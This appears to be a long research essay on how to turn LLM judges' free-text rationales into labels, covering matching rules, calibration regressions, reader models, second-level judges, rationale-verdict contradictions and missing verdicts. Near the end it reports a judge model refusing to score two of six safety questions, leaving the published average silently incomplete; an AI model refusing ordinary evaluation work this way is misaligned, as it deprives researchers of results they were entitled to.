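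A simple rule beat all the trained classifiers overall. It splits each option into words and numbers, calculates the fraction of them that appear in the response, and picks the option with the highest fraction, or "none" if there is a tie or no match. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, scored 90% on the questionnaire, 83% on the science questions and 65% on the mixed set. A smaller version matched the rule's 96% on the questionnaire but scored only 60% and 59% on the other two sets. The smaller model had apparently learned the options in its training data better than the general task.

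The entropy-based versions never assigned the label "none" on the science questions or the mixed set, perhaps because the threshold was too high. In the mixed set, 22% of the responses belonged in that category, so these versions could have labelled at most 78% of it correctly.

This is good evidence against training a classifier for judges whose output normally states the label explicitly. It is weaker evidence about free rationales, because responses to multiple-choice questions usually repeat the option, which suits word matching, and because Stroligo and colleagues discarded the responses (under 10%) on which their annotators disagreed. They also note that trained models have done better than simpler methods on open-ended answers.

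As described, the winning rule would also mislabel some ambiguous responses. One of the paper's examples is the response "1. sometimes", where the options include "1. never or seldom" and "3. sometimes". The rule would find one of the four parts of "1. never or seldom" and one of the two parts of "3. sometimes", so it would record "3. sometimes" instead of "none".

### Predicting a score from the rationale

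A trained model can also take the embedding itself as input. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, start from a judge that writes a rationale e and a score b, and fit a regression that predicts the score a person would give:

predicted score = w · φ(e) + v × b + c

Here φ(e) is the embedding of the rationale, w holds one weight for each number in it, v is the weight on the judge's own score, and c is a constant. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimise

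Σ (predicted score − human score)² + γ × (‖w‖² + v²)

The second term penalises large weights, which matters when an embedding has thousands of numbers and the training set has only a few hundred examples. If w and c are 0 and v is 1, the formula returns the judge's score unchanged, so the regression can learn to keep that score when the rationale adds no information.

For pairs of responses, the best of their designs has the judge assess each response separately. It then estimates the probability that the first is better as

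σ(w · (φ(e₁) − φ(e₂)) + v × log(b₁ / b₂) + c)

where σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and a tenth of the available training data, the results were:

| Test set | Source of the target labels | Training examples | Judge alone | Best regression | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, squared error | People | 859 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 3.07 |
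| Helpfulness, squared error | People | 2,030 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 2.16 |
| Offset Bias, accuracy on pairs | Errors planted in one response | 680 | 61.5% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| Nectar, accuracy on pairs | Rankings by GPT-4 | 8,390 | 71.0% | 69.4% | 77.0% |

The squared errors fell by more than a third, but on the summaries the correlation with human scores also fell, from 0.28 to 0.23. The regression's predictions were closer to the typical human score but no better at distinguishing good summaries from bad. One judge rarely gave the scores of 5 and 6 that people often gave, and the regression learned to give them. This correction is useful if the aim is an accurate average, but it provides little evidence about whether the rationales contained extra information.

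The gain on Offset Bias, from 61.5% to 80.0%, is more impressive. Each pair in that set contains a good response and a fluent one with a serious flaw, and the gain suggests that the rationales differed in ways that the judge's scores did not reflect. The results on Nectar show that such gains are far from guaranteed, and neither set has human labels. The published version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), rightly limits its claim of consistent improvement to the measures that each regression was fitted to optimise.

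### Whose verdict does the label record?

This regression predicts human scores, as Sahoo and colleagues intended, rather than extracting the judge's verdict. On Offset Bias, its accuracy is 18.5 points higher than the judge's, so it must disagree with the judge's own scores on at least 18% of the pairs, counting any ties in the judge's scores as disagreements. Someone trying to extract the judge's verdicts could build the same kind of predictor by accident.

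Suppose a judge praises long answers as "thorough and well organised" and passes them, while human graders fail most of them for padding. If a researcher trains a classifier on the judge's rationales paired with the human grades, it will learn to label "thorough and well organised" as "fail", even when the rationale ends in a clear pass. Anyone using its labels to study the judge would find little sign of a bias towards long answers, because the labels follow the human grades instead of the judge's verdicts.

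The corrected label is better for estimating how people would grade a model, but the judge's own verdict is needed to find out how often the judge passes answers, whether it is biased or whether a new prompt has changed its behaviour. A table headed "judge verdicts" is misleading if it contains corrected labels. A classifier trained on human grades may also pick up cues unrelated to the judge's opinion, such as the topic of the item, if people graded some topics more harshly.

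Published methods differ in how clearly they separate the judge's ratings from human scores. In *SAJA*, the judge fills in a fixed rubric once per item, and a small trained model uses the answers to explicitly predict human scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes both in one statistical model. It assumes that each response has an underlying human preference score and estimates how the judge's ratings deviate from it as a function of measurable features, so that the deviation can be reported.

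Training on labels from coders who read only the judge's text fixes the accidental version of this problem, because the same regression or classifier then learns to recover the judge's verdict.

The items on which the judge and the human grader disagree can show whether an existing classifier extracts the judge's verdict or predicts the human label, because the two are the same on all other items. A faithful extraction rule should return the judge's verdict on nearly all of these items. The entailment model in *PRIMEAPE* returned the judge's verdict on 70% of them and the human choice on 14%. That 14% looks like ordinary error, since the model was not trained on the human choices, and a model that is wrong 30% of the time with two wrong labels to choose from would pick the human one about 15% of the time by chance. If a trained classifier returned the human label on half of these items, it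 would be partly predicting human labels, and a column heading that described its output as the judge's verdicts would be wrong.

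## Using a second model to read the first

Large language models usually handle negation and hedging better than embedding and entailment models do, so many researchers give the judge's output to a reader model and ask it for the label. The main risk is that the reader assesses the judged item itself instead of reporting the judge's conclusion.

### Reporting a verdict or judging again

Suppose a judge marks a proof and writes this (the example is invented):

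> Every step holds. Since x = y, the student divides both sides by x − y, which is fine. Verdict: pass.

The judge's verdict of "pass" is wrong because x − y is zero. The second model should record "pass" if its task is to report the judge's verdict, or "fail" if its task is to assess the proof. Anyone studying the judge needs the first label, because the second would hide the judge's mistake.

The reader's task depends on its prompt and on what it can see. In their study of security flaws, Cichoń and Dmitruk asked readers whether an analysis concluded that a function was vulnerable, and added, "Judge only what the analysis concludes, not the code." They also left out the code, which is probably the stronger safeguard, since a model can ignore an instruction. But a rationale may still contain enough detail for the reader to form its own opinion, as the one above does.

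The reader's question should also match the judge's. The tested models were asked whether a function contained "a memory-safety or security vulnerability", but the readers were asked whether the analysis found an "exploitable" one, which is a narrower category. If an analysis describes a real flaw that nobody could exploit, the tested model is right to answer "vulnerable" and the reader is right to answer "no".

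Sometimes researchers want the second model to make its own assessment, in which case it shouldn't see the first model's answer. In *TS-Skill*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions about time series such as stock prices and server loads. To check answers that a model had written from a description of the data, they gave a second model the question and a plot of the series, but not the proposed answer, because the model might simply have agreed with it. A third model, which didn't have to solve the problem itself, compared the two answers and flagged severe contradictions for a person to review.

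Other researchers combine reading and marking. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that none was designed to test whether models follow a format. They therefore replaced the benchmarks' format rules with one reader that extracts each answer and marks it. This reader can accept "Fancy Bear" where the answer key has "APT28", because both names refer to the same hacking group. Combining the steps is sensible for short factual answers, but a wrong mark could come from misreading the answer or from misjudging whether it matches the key. Their software stores the raw output and the extracted answer, so people can check which error occurred.

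### Two trained readers

In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small models only to extract answers. Each one receives a question, another model's response and the list of possible answers, but not the correct answer. It returns the option that the response gives as its final answer.

The second model looks for a sentence that gives the final answer, either directly ("B"), in a stock phrase ("The answer is B") or by turning the question into a statement ("Mark will be 30 in ten years"). If there is exactly one such sentence, the option it gives is the label. If there are several and the response contains step-by-step reasoning, the label comes from the one after the reasoning. In all other cases the label is "[No valid answer]". Two conflicting answers with no reasoning are therefore labelled "[No valid answer]", whereas a pattern cascade would pick one of them.

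GPT-4 labelled the response in each of the 26,900 training examples twice, using different prompts. People then relabelled all the maths questions and any response whose two labels differed. People also labelled all 4,482 responses in the main test, which covered 11 kinds of task that were not in the training data.

| Method | Extracted the right option | Gave the right final mark |
|---|---|---|
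| OpenCompass, pattern search (lettered options and maths only) | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| LM Eval Harness, pattern search | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

The final marks are more accurate than the extracted options because some extraction errors don't affect the mark. If the right answer is A, the response gives C and the rule extracts B, the mark is still "incorrect". This can happen only when there are three or more options. When a judge can only pass or fail an item, extracting the wrong verdict always produces the wrong label.

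The comparison somewhat disadvantages pattern searches, because the prompts behind these responses did not ask for a fixed closing phrase. In another test, where Yu and colleagues say the prompts did restrict the format, LM Eval Harness extracted 81.1% of answers correctly and the smallest xFinder 96.9%. In the main test, GPT-4 extracted only 69.6% correctly. This is odd, since GPT-4 had supplied most of the training labels, and the low score may be due more to the prompt than to the model. Either way, the score is a poor guide to how well current models would do.

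An overlapping team moved from extracting answers to marking them in *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Their model reads the question, the full response and the reference answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". They designed it for reasoning models, whose long outputs contain intermediate results and revisions. It also has to recognise equivalent answers, such as "100" and "one hundred", and tolerate badly formatted formulas.

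Chen and colleagues trained 14 versions on about 43,000 examples and tested them on 6,468 more from datasets not used in training. Accuracy was 95.5% for the smallest version and 96.7% for the best, which has 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o reached 96.2% with an ordinary prompt, so training improved accuracy by at most half a point over a good general model. The better reason to use a small reader is that it costs less. But the smallest version is clearly weaker on maths, where its F1 score was 80.0%, compared with 87.9% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

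xFinder's design is the one to copy for reading judges' verdicts. A reader like xVerify, given a judge's rationale and the human grade as the reference answer, would report only whether the judge agreed with the human. If the human grade is "pass", a result of "incorrect" could mean either that the judge wrote "fail" or that it never reached a verdict.

### Three readers, 68 models

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran the largest test of reader models on this kind of output. They had 68 models examine 1,000 pairs of functions, each pair made up of a function with a security flaw and the same function after a repair. Each model judged every function three times, and it got a pair right if the majority of its verdicts flagged the flawed version and cleared the repaired one. Each reader then labelled all of the roughly 400,000 resulting outputs, answering in a single true-or-false field. The researchers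 compared that answer with the verdict line that their parser had found.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement with the verdict line | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| Lowest agreement for any tested model | 63% | 66% | 63% |
| Median change in score | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Range of changes in score | −0.03 to +0.17 | −0.11 to +0.15 | 0.00 to +0.17 |
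| Share labelled "vulnerable" when there was no verdict line | 44% | 57% | 45% |

For a typical judge that writes the requested verdict line, having a second model read its output adds cost but changes little. The large changes come from a few judges, for quite different reasons.

Some models wrote a clear verdict in the wrong form. Ministral-3-8B put the verdict word in bold, and the parser missed it for 14.1% of functions. A search pattern that allows bold type raised the score from 0.083 to 0.114 without a second model. VulnLLM-R-7B often used a phrase from its training, "Correct Answer: vulnerable", and having a second model read those outputs raised its score from 0.07 to 0.12. Another search pattern would presumably have caught most of them too. It is harder to replace the second model with a search pattern for a small DeepSeek-R1 model that wrote no verdict line in 19% of its outputs.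 Its score rose from 0.10 to between 0.16 and 0.20, depending on which model read the outputs.

The biggest change was for a version of gpt-oss-20b altered to stop it refusing requests. Its verdict lines marked both functions as vulnerable in 99% of pairs, so its score was only 0.006. The analysis contradicted the verdict line in about a third of outputs, according to all three readers, and using their labels instead gave scores of 0.16 to 0.18.

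The higher score is weak evidence that the readers recovered the first model's actual verdicts, because the scoring penalises any model that always gives the same answer. A model that flagged 65% of functions at random would get 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23 of the pairs right, so relabelling a random third of the outputs would have raised the score at least as much. Someone would have to read a sample of the analyses to find out whether the readers were right.

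About 5,200 outputs had no verdict line. The readers still labelled more than 99% of these, but the proportions of true and false differed between readers, so the label depends partly on the choice of reader. In a smaller test with commercial readers, Grok 4.3 labelled all 86 empty outputs "not vulnerable", although an empty output contains no verdict. The prompt offered only true and false, with no equivalent of xFinder's "[No valid answer]". Adding that option would help, and a program can check for empty outputs before it calls a reader.

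### A reader with one-sided errors

The reader gpt-oss-120b disagreed with verdict lines more often than the other two readers, almost always by recording "vulnerable" when the line was "not vulnerable". Most of these disagreements concerned repaired functions (450 of 728 for the tested model Qwen3.6-27B). They do the most damage there because a wrong "vulnerable" on the repaired function makes the pair count as wrong even when the tested model judged both functions correctly.

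With this reader, GPT-5.2's score dropped from 0.111 to 0.064, and GLM-4.7-Flash's dropped from 0.132 to 0.057. The Qwen3.6 models, the strongest open models when scored with the parser, lost 0.06 to 0.11, but at most 0.03 with either of the other readers.

Such losses can occur even with a median agreement of 96.8%, because errors in a rare label barely lower overall agreement. GPT-5.2 flags about 88 of every 100 functions and clears 12. If a reader turns three of those 12 into "vulnerable", it still agrees with the verdict line on 97% of functions, but it has lost a quarter of the "not vulnerable" verdicts, and every correct pair needs one.

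Cichoń and Dmitruk give no cause. Analyses of repaired functions may often describe the danger that the repair prevents, or mention a minor weakness before dismissing it. A reader that gives such passages too much weight is partly judging the function again. This would explain why so many of the errors are on repaired functions, but it is a guess. The experiment does establish that the prompt alone doesn't determine which task a reader performs, because the other two readers had the same prompt and the same texts.

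They recommend requiring a verdict line, extracting it with a fixed parser and publishing how often a reader disagrees. That seems right to me only if the published results also show the direction of the disagreements.

 A simple two-by-two count of line against reader would have exposed the problem with gpt-oss-120b at once.

### Asking for a second opinion

Some researchers use a second model to correct the first. Biskupski and Kleber tested a *second-level judge*, which receives the original task and the first judge's full output. The second judge either approves the assessment or replaces the explanation and verdict with its own. They tried this with six models and three prompts, and each model reviewed its own work.

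Nearly every combination got worse. The average F1 score fell by 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the largest drops were in two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Gemini 1.5 Flash with a detailed list of criteria was one of the few exceptions, and it barely improved. Biskupski and Kleber cite earlier findings that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. All six models are old, so the size of the effect may be different for newer ones.

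*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a more targeted review. GPT-4o labelled about 3,100 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, an organisation that supports open-source software. The six categories covered arguments members used when evaluating a project, such as how engaged its mentors were. One of the researchers then checked 60 positive labels per category and found that 8% to 53% were wrong, depending on the category.

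In each error, GPT-4o had either misapplied a definition or counted an email that only debated whether a criterion was relevant. The researchers described both kinds of error in a prompt for a second GPT-4o call, the critic, which received the email, the definition and the first call's rationale. The critic reviewed only positive labels and was supposed to overturn a label only if none of the reasons given for it was valid.

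The critic reviewed the four categories with the most errors. Its decisions agreed with the human check at a kappa of 0.60 to 0.70, and the F1 scores of the final labels rose by 0.04 to 0.25. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tested the critic on the same emails they had used to work out the list of errors.

The critic had specific information about likely mistakes, which the second-level judge lacked. It also worked on labels that were often wrong. This matters because a reviewer that is quite good at finding mistakes can still do harm if the first judge rarely makes any. For mentor engagement, 32 of the 60 positive labels were wrong, and the critic removed 27 of those along with 7 of the 28 good ones. If only 5 of the 60 had been wrong, as in the category for corporate involvement, a critic with the same error rates would have removed about 4 bad labels and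 14 good ones.

A label from a second-level judge or a critic is a new judgement, so it belongs in a separate column from the first judge's verdict.

### Who reads the reader?

The second model's output is also text, so it needs its own extraction step, and so would the output of a third model added to read the second. Adding a model can also make the formatting worse. As a second-level judge, Qwen2.5 7B produced many more malformed outputs on complicated items than it had as a first judge.

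A closed set of labels stops this chain. If the reader must return one of three fixed values and a program rejects everything else, no prose is left to interpret. Constrained output can enforce this. Dunivin and colleagues use a critic that writes a short analysis and then fills in a true-or-false field, and only the field decides the label.

It is often better to have the judge itself choose from a closed set of labels, as the reader does, which makes the reader unnecessary. A reader is useful when researchers can't control the judge's format, for instance because they are working with stored outputs or with a judge that learned its own format in training.

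Fixed labels make the reader's answer unambiguous, but the answer can still be wrong. A second reader may make the same mistakes as the first, such as labelling empty outputs, so the reader's labels have to be checked against a sample of the judge's outputs that people have double-coded. People make mistakes too, but they are the right standard because the label is supposed to record what a careful person following the codebook would take the judge to have concluded.

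The sample has to include the difficult cases. If a reader and a parser agree on 96.8% of outputs, a random sample of 200 will contain only about six disagreements. It is better to draw separate samples from the outputs they disagree on, those with no verdict line, and the rest. The last group still needs checking because the reader and the parser can both accept a verdict line that the rationale contradicts.

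The results of checking a second model against human labels apply only to that model. Berriche and colleagues advise researchers who use a model for scoring to keep the model, prompt and decoding settings fixed and to store the raw outputs. If a provider retires the second model, researchers can run its replacement on the same human-labelled sample before trusting its labels.

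## What a label leaves out

A label can match the judge's conclusion and still be a poor substitute for its text. "Pass" is a fair label for both "every step checks out" and "probably fine, although I couldn't follow step 4", but most people would want to check a solution that got the second verdict before relying on it.

### A limit on every extraction rule

Information theory puts a number on this loss. Let T be the truth about an item (good or bad), R the judge's rationale and L the label. *Entropy* measures uncertainty about T in bits:

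H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

It is 1 bit when good and bad are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The *mutual information* between T and R is the average amount of uncertainty that reading the rationale removes:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

If a rule computes the label from the rationale alone, the label can't add anything about the item that the rationale lacks. This is the *data-processing inequality*:

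I(T; L) ≤ I(T; R)

The limit applies to pattern searches, embeddings and reader models, however capable they are. A label reaches the limit only if it keeps every distinction in the rationale that bears on the truth. A reader model that also sees the item can exceed the limit, but then it is partly judging the item again.

The inequality limits information but does not limit accuracy. The regression by Sahoo and colleagues could outperform the judge's own scores without exceeding that limit because it also used the judge's rationales.

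Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts:

| Judge's conclusion | Verdicts | Bad items among them |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| Hedged pass | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Fail | 20 | 18 (90%) |

In total 29 items are bad, so the entropy before reading any verdict is 0.869 bits. The entropies within the three groups are 0.286, 0.971 and 0.469, and their weighted average is

0.6 × 0.286 + 0.2 × 0.971 + 0.2 × 0.469 = 0.460

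The three-way label therefore carries 0.869 − 0.460 ≈ 0.41 bits about whether an item is bad. Merging the two kinds of pass gives a group of 80 items, 11 of them bad, with an entropy of 0.578. The average entropy becomes 0.8 × 0.578 + 0.2 × 0.469 = 0.556, which leaves 0.869 − 0.556 ≈ 0.31 bits, nearly a quarter less. Merging the hedged passes with the fails instead would leave 0.32 bits, so the loss is about the same either way.

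The loss matters when someone uses the labels to choose which items to check. A reviewer with time to check 20 passed items would find 8 bad ones by reading the hedged passes, but only about 3 by picking at random from the merged group. The loss doesn't affect a count of how many items the judge passed.

Coarse labels can also make a judge look inconsistent when it isn't. *TrustJudge* counts an inconsistency whenever a judge gives two answers the same score but prefers one of them in a direct comparison. But two answers can both deserve a 4 out of 5 and still differ slightly in quality. The paper also counts cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. A judge that notices only differences above half a point would produce this pattern with answers worth 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8. Scoring one answer higher and then preferring the other is stronger evidence of real inconsistency.

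### When the rationale contradicts the verdict

A label taken from the verdict line doesn't show whether the judge argued for the opposite conclusion. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often judges do this. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether each solution met the requirement. One prompt asked only for YES or NO, a second asked for the verdict and then an explanation, and a third also asked for a corrected version of any rejected code.

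GPT-4o then read each verdict with its explanation and labelled the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. Its instructions were to check only whether the two matched and not to judge the code.

Across the two prompts that asked for explanations, 63 of GPT-4o's own outputs and 313 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were contradictory or unclear. Jin and Chen report only counts, but each prompt covered a little over 1,400 solutions, so the rates are roughly 2% and 11%. When the prompt also asked for a fix, Gemini's count on the largest set of tasks fell from 141 to 97, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 60 to 89.

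The outright contradictions ran in different directions for different judges:

| Judge | Contradictions | Verdict NO, explanation favourable | Verdict YES, explanation critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

If the explanation overrode the verdict in these cases, GPT-4o's pass rate would rise by about two percentage points and Gemini's would fall by about four. The difference between their pass rates would change by nearly six points because of a rule that many researchers never write down. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o did all the checking and may have been more lenient with its own explanations.

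*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* counts an explanation as inconsistent if it contradicts the verdict or is too vague to support it. For scores from 0 to 10, it sensibly tolerates small differences, because a paragraph of mild praise could mean 6 or 7. Unlike a contradictory explanation, a vague one gives no reason to think that the verdict is a slip. About half of Gemini's 313 cases were merely unclear, so it is worth reporting vague and contradictory explanations separately.

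### Should the verdict or the prose win?

The best reason to rely on the verdict is that the judge was prompted to put its conclusion there. A rationale also contains points the judge considered and rejected, and a reader who finds one convincing may mistake it for the conclusion.

An experiment in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) illustrates how easily this could happen. In one scenario, a patient's dose has gone from 15 mg to 20 mg, and a draft recommends 25 mg. The draft must also name the previous dose, which the patient would return to if there are side effects. That should be 20 mg, but the patient's record lists "Previous Dose: 15mg". A reviewer objects to the draft's choice of previous dose, and the model under test must decide whether the objection is correct.

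When the objection was correct, the six models together still rejected it in 1,073 of 8,400 trials. A separate model read the rationales for these wrong verdicts and found that 722 (67%) stated the correct reading of "previous", but that in 697 of those another consideration, nearly always the field label, decided the verdict. Anyone scanning these rationales for sound reasoning would often have found it, and might have recorded the correct answer about the dose instead of the judge's actual verdict.

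The case for trusting a judge's explanation over its verdict is strongest when the verdict comes first, as it did in Jin and Chen's prompts. A model that starts with NO and then explains why the code works may have discovered its mistake along the way. How much weight the verdict deserves in such cases depends on how often the judge's verdicts are right. On the largest set of tasks, with the prompt that asked for an explanation, GPT-4o rejected every buggy solution but also 74% of the correct ones. Only about 57% of its NO verdicts were right, so a favourable explanation after one of them is probably the better guide to the code. About 85% of Gemini's YES verdicts were right, so it would take a good argument to overturn one.

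Neither argument requires the rationale to reveal what caused the verdict, and some evidence suggests that it may not. On another set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct solutions when asked only for a verdict, and 59% when asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. Since the verdict came first, the explanations can't have caused the extra rejections. The request for an explanation apparently did, perhaps by suggesting that there was a fault to explain. Yet the explanations that Jin and Chen describe give other reasons, such as missing steps or mishandled boundary cases.

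Reasoning written before the verdict may not accurately record how the judge reached it either. Ekekezie cites earlier work in which models' reasoning traces did not reliably reflect their internal computations and sometimes did not match their final outputs.

The output format may also affect the verdict, independently of the judge's assessment. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a case in which changing only the requested format changed how firmly the model committed to its judgement. The paper's hypothesis is that models have a shared mechanism for evaluation and separate ones that turn the result into each format. If so, some conflicts between verdict and prose could arise at the output stage, after a coherent evaluation.

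To record what the judge concluded when its verdict contradicts its reasoning, I would use the verdict if it comes after the reasoning. If the verdict comes first, it is better to record a "conflict" until someone has read a sample. Researchers should put the rule in the codebook, and in the prompt of any reader model, before anyone sees the results. They should also publish the share of outputs that conflict, because the choice of rule can't change the pass rate by more than that.

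### The same label for different reasons

Two people can choose the same label for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with clinicians on whether chatbots' answers to medical questions were complete, meaning they omitted nothing important to the patient's safety. The study used three judge models with several scoring prompts. When a judge and a clinician reached the same verdict, GPT-5 Mini compared their reasons.

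| Shared verdict | Pairs | Same concern | Partial overlap | Entirely different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 8,725 | 24.6% | 45.2% | 30.2% |
| Complete | 6,211 | 49.4% | about 1% | 49.3% |

In one case, the clinician and the judge both marked an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy as incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge marked it incomplete because it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and didn't mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that rule out weightlifting. If a system rewrote the answer to fix the omissions the judge identified, the clinician's warning would still be missing.

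The 49.3% for "complete" verdicts is less alarming than it looks, because it includes pairs in which the judge and the clinician agreed that nothing important was missing but one noted a small gap that the other did not mention.

The result for "incomplete" verdicts is more serious, but it partly reflects how weak these judges were. Across all the study's counts, judges and clinicians agreed 55% of the time, when chance alone would give 49%, which is a kappa of only about 0.13. When so much agreement is due to chance, we should expect their reasons to differ. A judge that agreed with clinicians far more often would probably share more of their reasons. Also, in one of the two datasets, clinicians wrote the criteria but GPT-4.1 decided which ones each answer met, so the clinicians' side of the comparison is not purely human.

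Jin and Chen made a similar comparison for bugs. When a model correctly rejected a buggy solution, its explanation matched the known symptom, such as wrong output, in at least 91% of cases for every model and set of tasks. It matched the known type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The lower figures may exaggerate the problem. In their example, a function that should count digits stops its loop when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The explanation identifies that condition and gives the correct one, which is enough for a programmer to fix the bug, but it counts as a mismatch because it describes the fault as missing logic and the benchmark classifies it as a wrong value.

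A simpler statistic is the share of items on which the judge is right and gives a reason that supports its verdict. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, calculated it for seven judges that compared a good answer with one containing a planted error. On 245 hard items, GPT-4o-mini gave a supporting reason for 75% of its correct verdicts. But it was seldom correct, so only about 20% of all items got a correct and supported verdict, against 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of correct verdicts that had a supporting reason ranged from 44% to 92% across judges, but these estimates are very rough. The 95% interval for the lowest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran from 11% to 78%.

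### Two reasonable labels, one box

A sarcastic comment might be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compares two ways of collecting ratings in such cases. *Forced choice* requires the rater to pick one option. *Response-set* rating has the rater select every option that could reasonably apply, so the possible answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes", "no" and "both".

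Let θ be the share of raters with each response set, and f the probability that a rater who would accept both options picks "yes" when forced to choose. Then

share choosing "yes" = θ(yes only) + f × θ(both)

Forced choice reveals only the left-hand side, and many combinations on the right give the same total. In this invented example, two comments are rated for toxicity and f is 0.5:

| | Yes only | Both | No only | Choose "yes" when forced | Consider "yes" reasonable |
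|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| Comment 2 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 55% | 55% |

A website that removes comments when at least 60% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable should remove only the first comment. With forced-choice ratings, it can't tell the comments apart. The paper proves that the response sets are recoverable from forced choices only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning each response set has its own option. Adding a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, would make the task fully specified.

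Forced choice also distorts comparisons between judges and people. Suppose people and the judge would all accept either label for a comment. If people usually choose "not toxic" and the judge usually chooses "toxic", their agreement score will be low even though they would accept the same labels. A judge that would accept a different set of labels could score higher if it usually chose "not toxic".

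In the published version's experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges chosen by their forced-choice agreement with people performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The size of the effect depends on how common such double readings are.

One of the paper's case studies, on five judges of online comments, shows this dependence. The original raters had chosen between "very toxic", "toxic" and an option that combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knew what share of the raters who picked the combined option would also have accepted "toxic", so the study tried several values. If the share was 20% or less, forced-choice agreement correctly selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 30% it still selected Claude, but Claude's moderation decisions matched the human ones for 55% of comments, while Mistral Small's matched for 84%. Researchers who have only forced-choice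 ratings can't tell how large the share is, but they could get an idea by collecting response sets on even a modest sample.

### Recording more than one label

The hedged rationale from the start of the report ("Mostly correct, though the final step is unsupported; I would not call this a pass") could have a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stated verdict | None |
| Conclusion of the rationale | Fail |
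| Other label the text could support | Partly correct |
| Strength of the conclusion | Hedged |
| Main reason | Unsupported step |

Adding an "unclear" or "maybe" category is the smallest change, and in the example with 100 verdicts it would restore the full 0.41 bits if it captured all the hedged passes. It can also reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations for the rating-indeterminacy paper, judges selected using one rating per item on a fully specified task were as good as those selected using three ratings per item on a task without a "both" option. The category needs a definition, because "the judge reached no conclusion", "the judge was unsure" and "both labels are reasonable" are different situations, and a coder who puts them all under "unclear" loses the distinction between them.

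Allowing several labels per item handles the last of those situations, but the user still has to decide how to treat items with more than one label. A content moderator might treat "toxic or not toxic" as toxic, while a researcher estimating how much speech is clearly toxic would not. Allowing several labels also makes agreement harder to calculate, because the score has to compare sets of labels.

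A confidence level can come from the judge, if the prompt asks for one, or from a coder who rates how firmly the rationale concludes. The two can differ, because a judge may state 95% confidence after three paragraphs of doubts. Neither is automatically the probability that the verdict is right. The 40% for hedged passes in the example came from knowing the truth about the items. In practice, someone has to check a sample of verdicts to estimate that figure.

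Reason codes record some of the differences between verdicts that have the same label. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code into twelve categories. In 14% the model had invented a requirement, and in 12% it had misread one. A better prompt might prevent some of those errors, but a reader couldn't tell that from a count of wrong rejections. The largest category, at 48%, was a general claim that the logic was wrong, often with no testable example. That category is too broad to help much in deciding what to fix.

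Each extra field is another coding task, with its own codebook entry and agreement score, and errors quickly reduce the benefit. Suppose the extraction rule in the 100-verdict example mistakes 5 of the hedged passes for clear ones and 5 of the clear passes for hedged ones. If those ten are typical of their groups, the three-way label carries 0.36 bits, which loses more than half of the gain over a plain pass or fail. A field that two careful coders can't fill in consistently is better left out, at least until the codebook defines it more clearly.

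## Missing, refused and unreadable verdicts

Researchers have to decide how unreadable outputs enter the pass rate, and silently skipping them is a decision too.

### Why a verdict is missing

A judge may refuse to assess an item. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, used Claude as the judge. Claude refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the tested model had answered. The safety average therefore covered only four questions, and the original report didn't mention this omission.

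A judge can also run out of tokens before giving its verdict, or give it in a form that the parser rejects. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the parser rejected 211 of 612 replies because the judge had wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes judges that returned valid JSON with nothing in the fields. A program that checks only for valid JSON would accept these replies.

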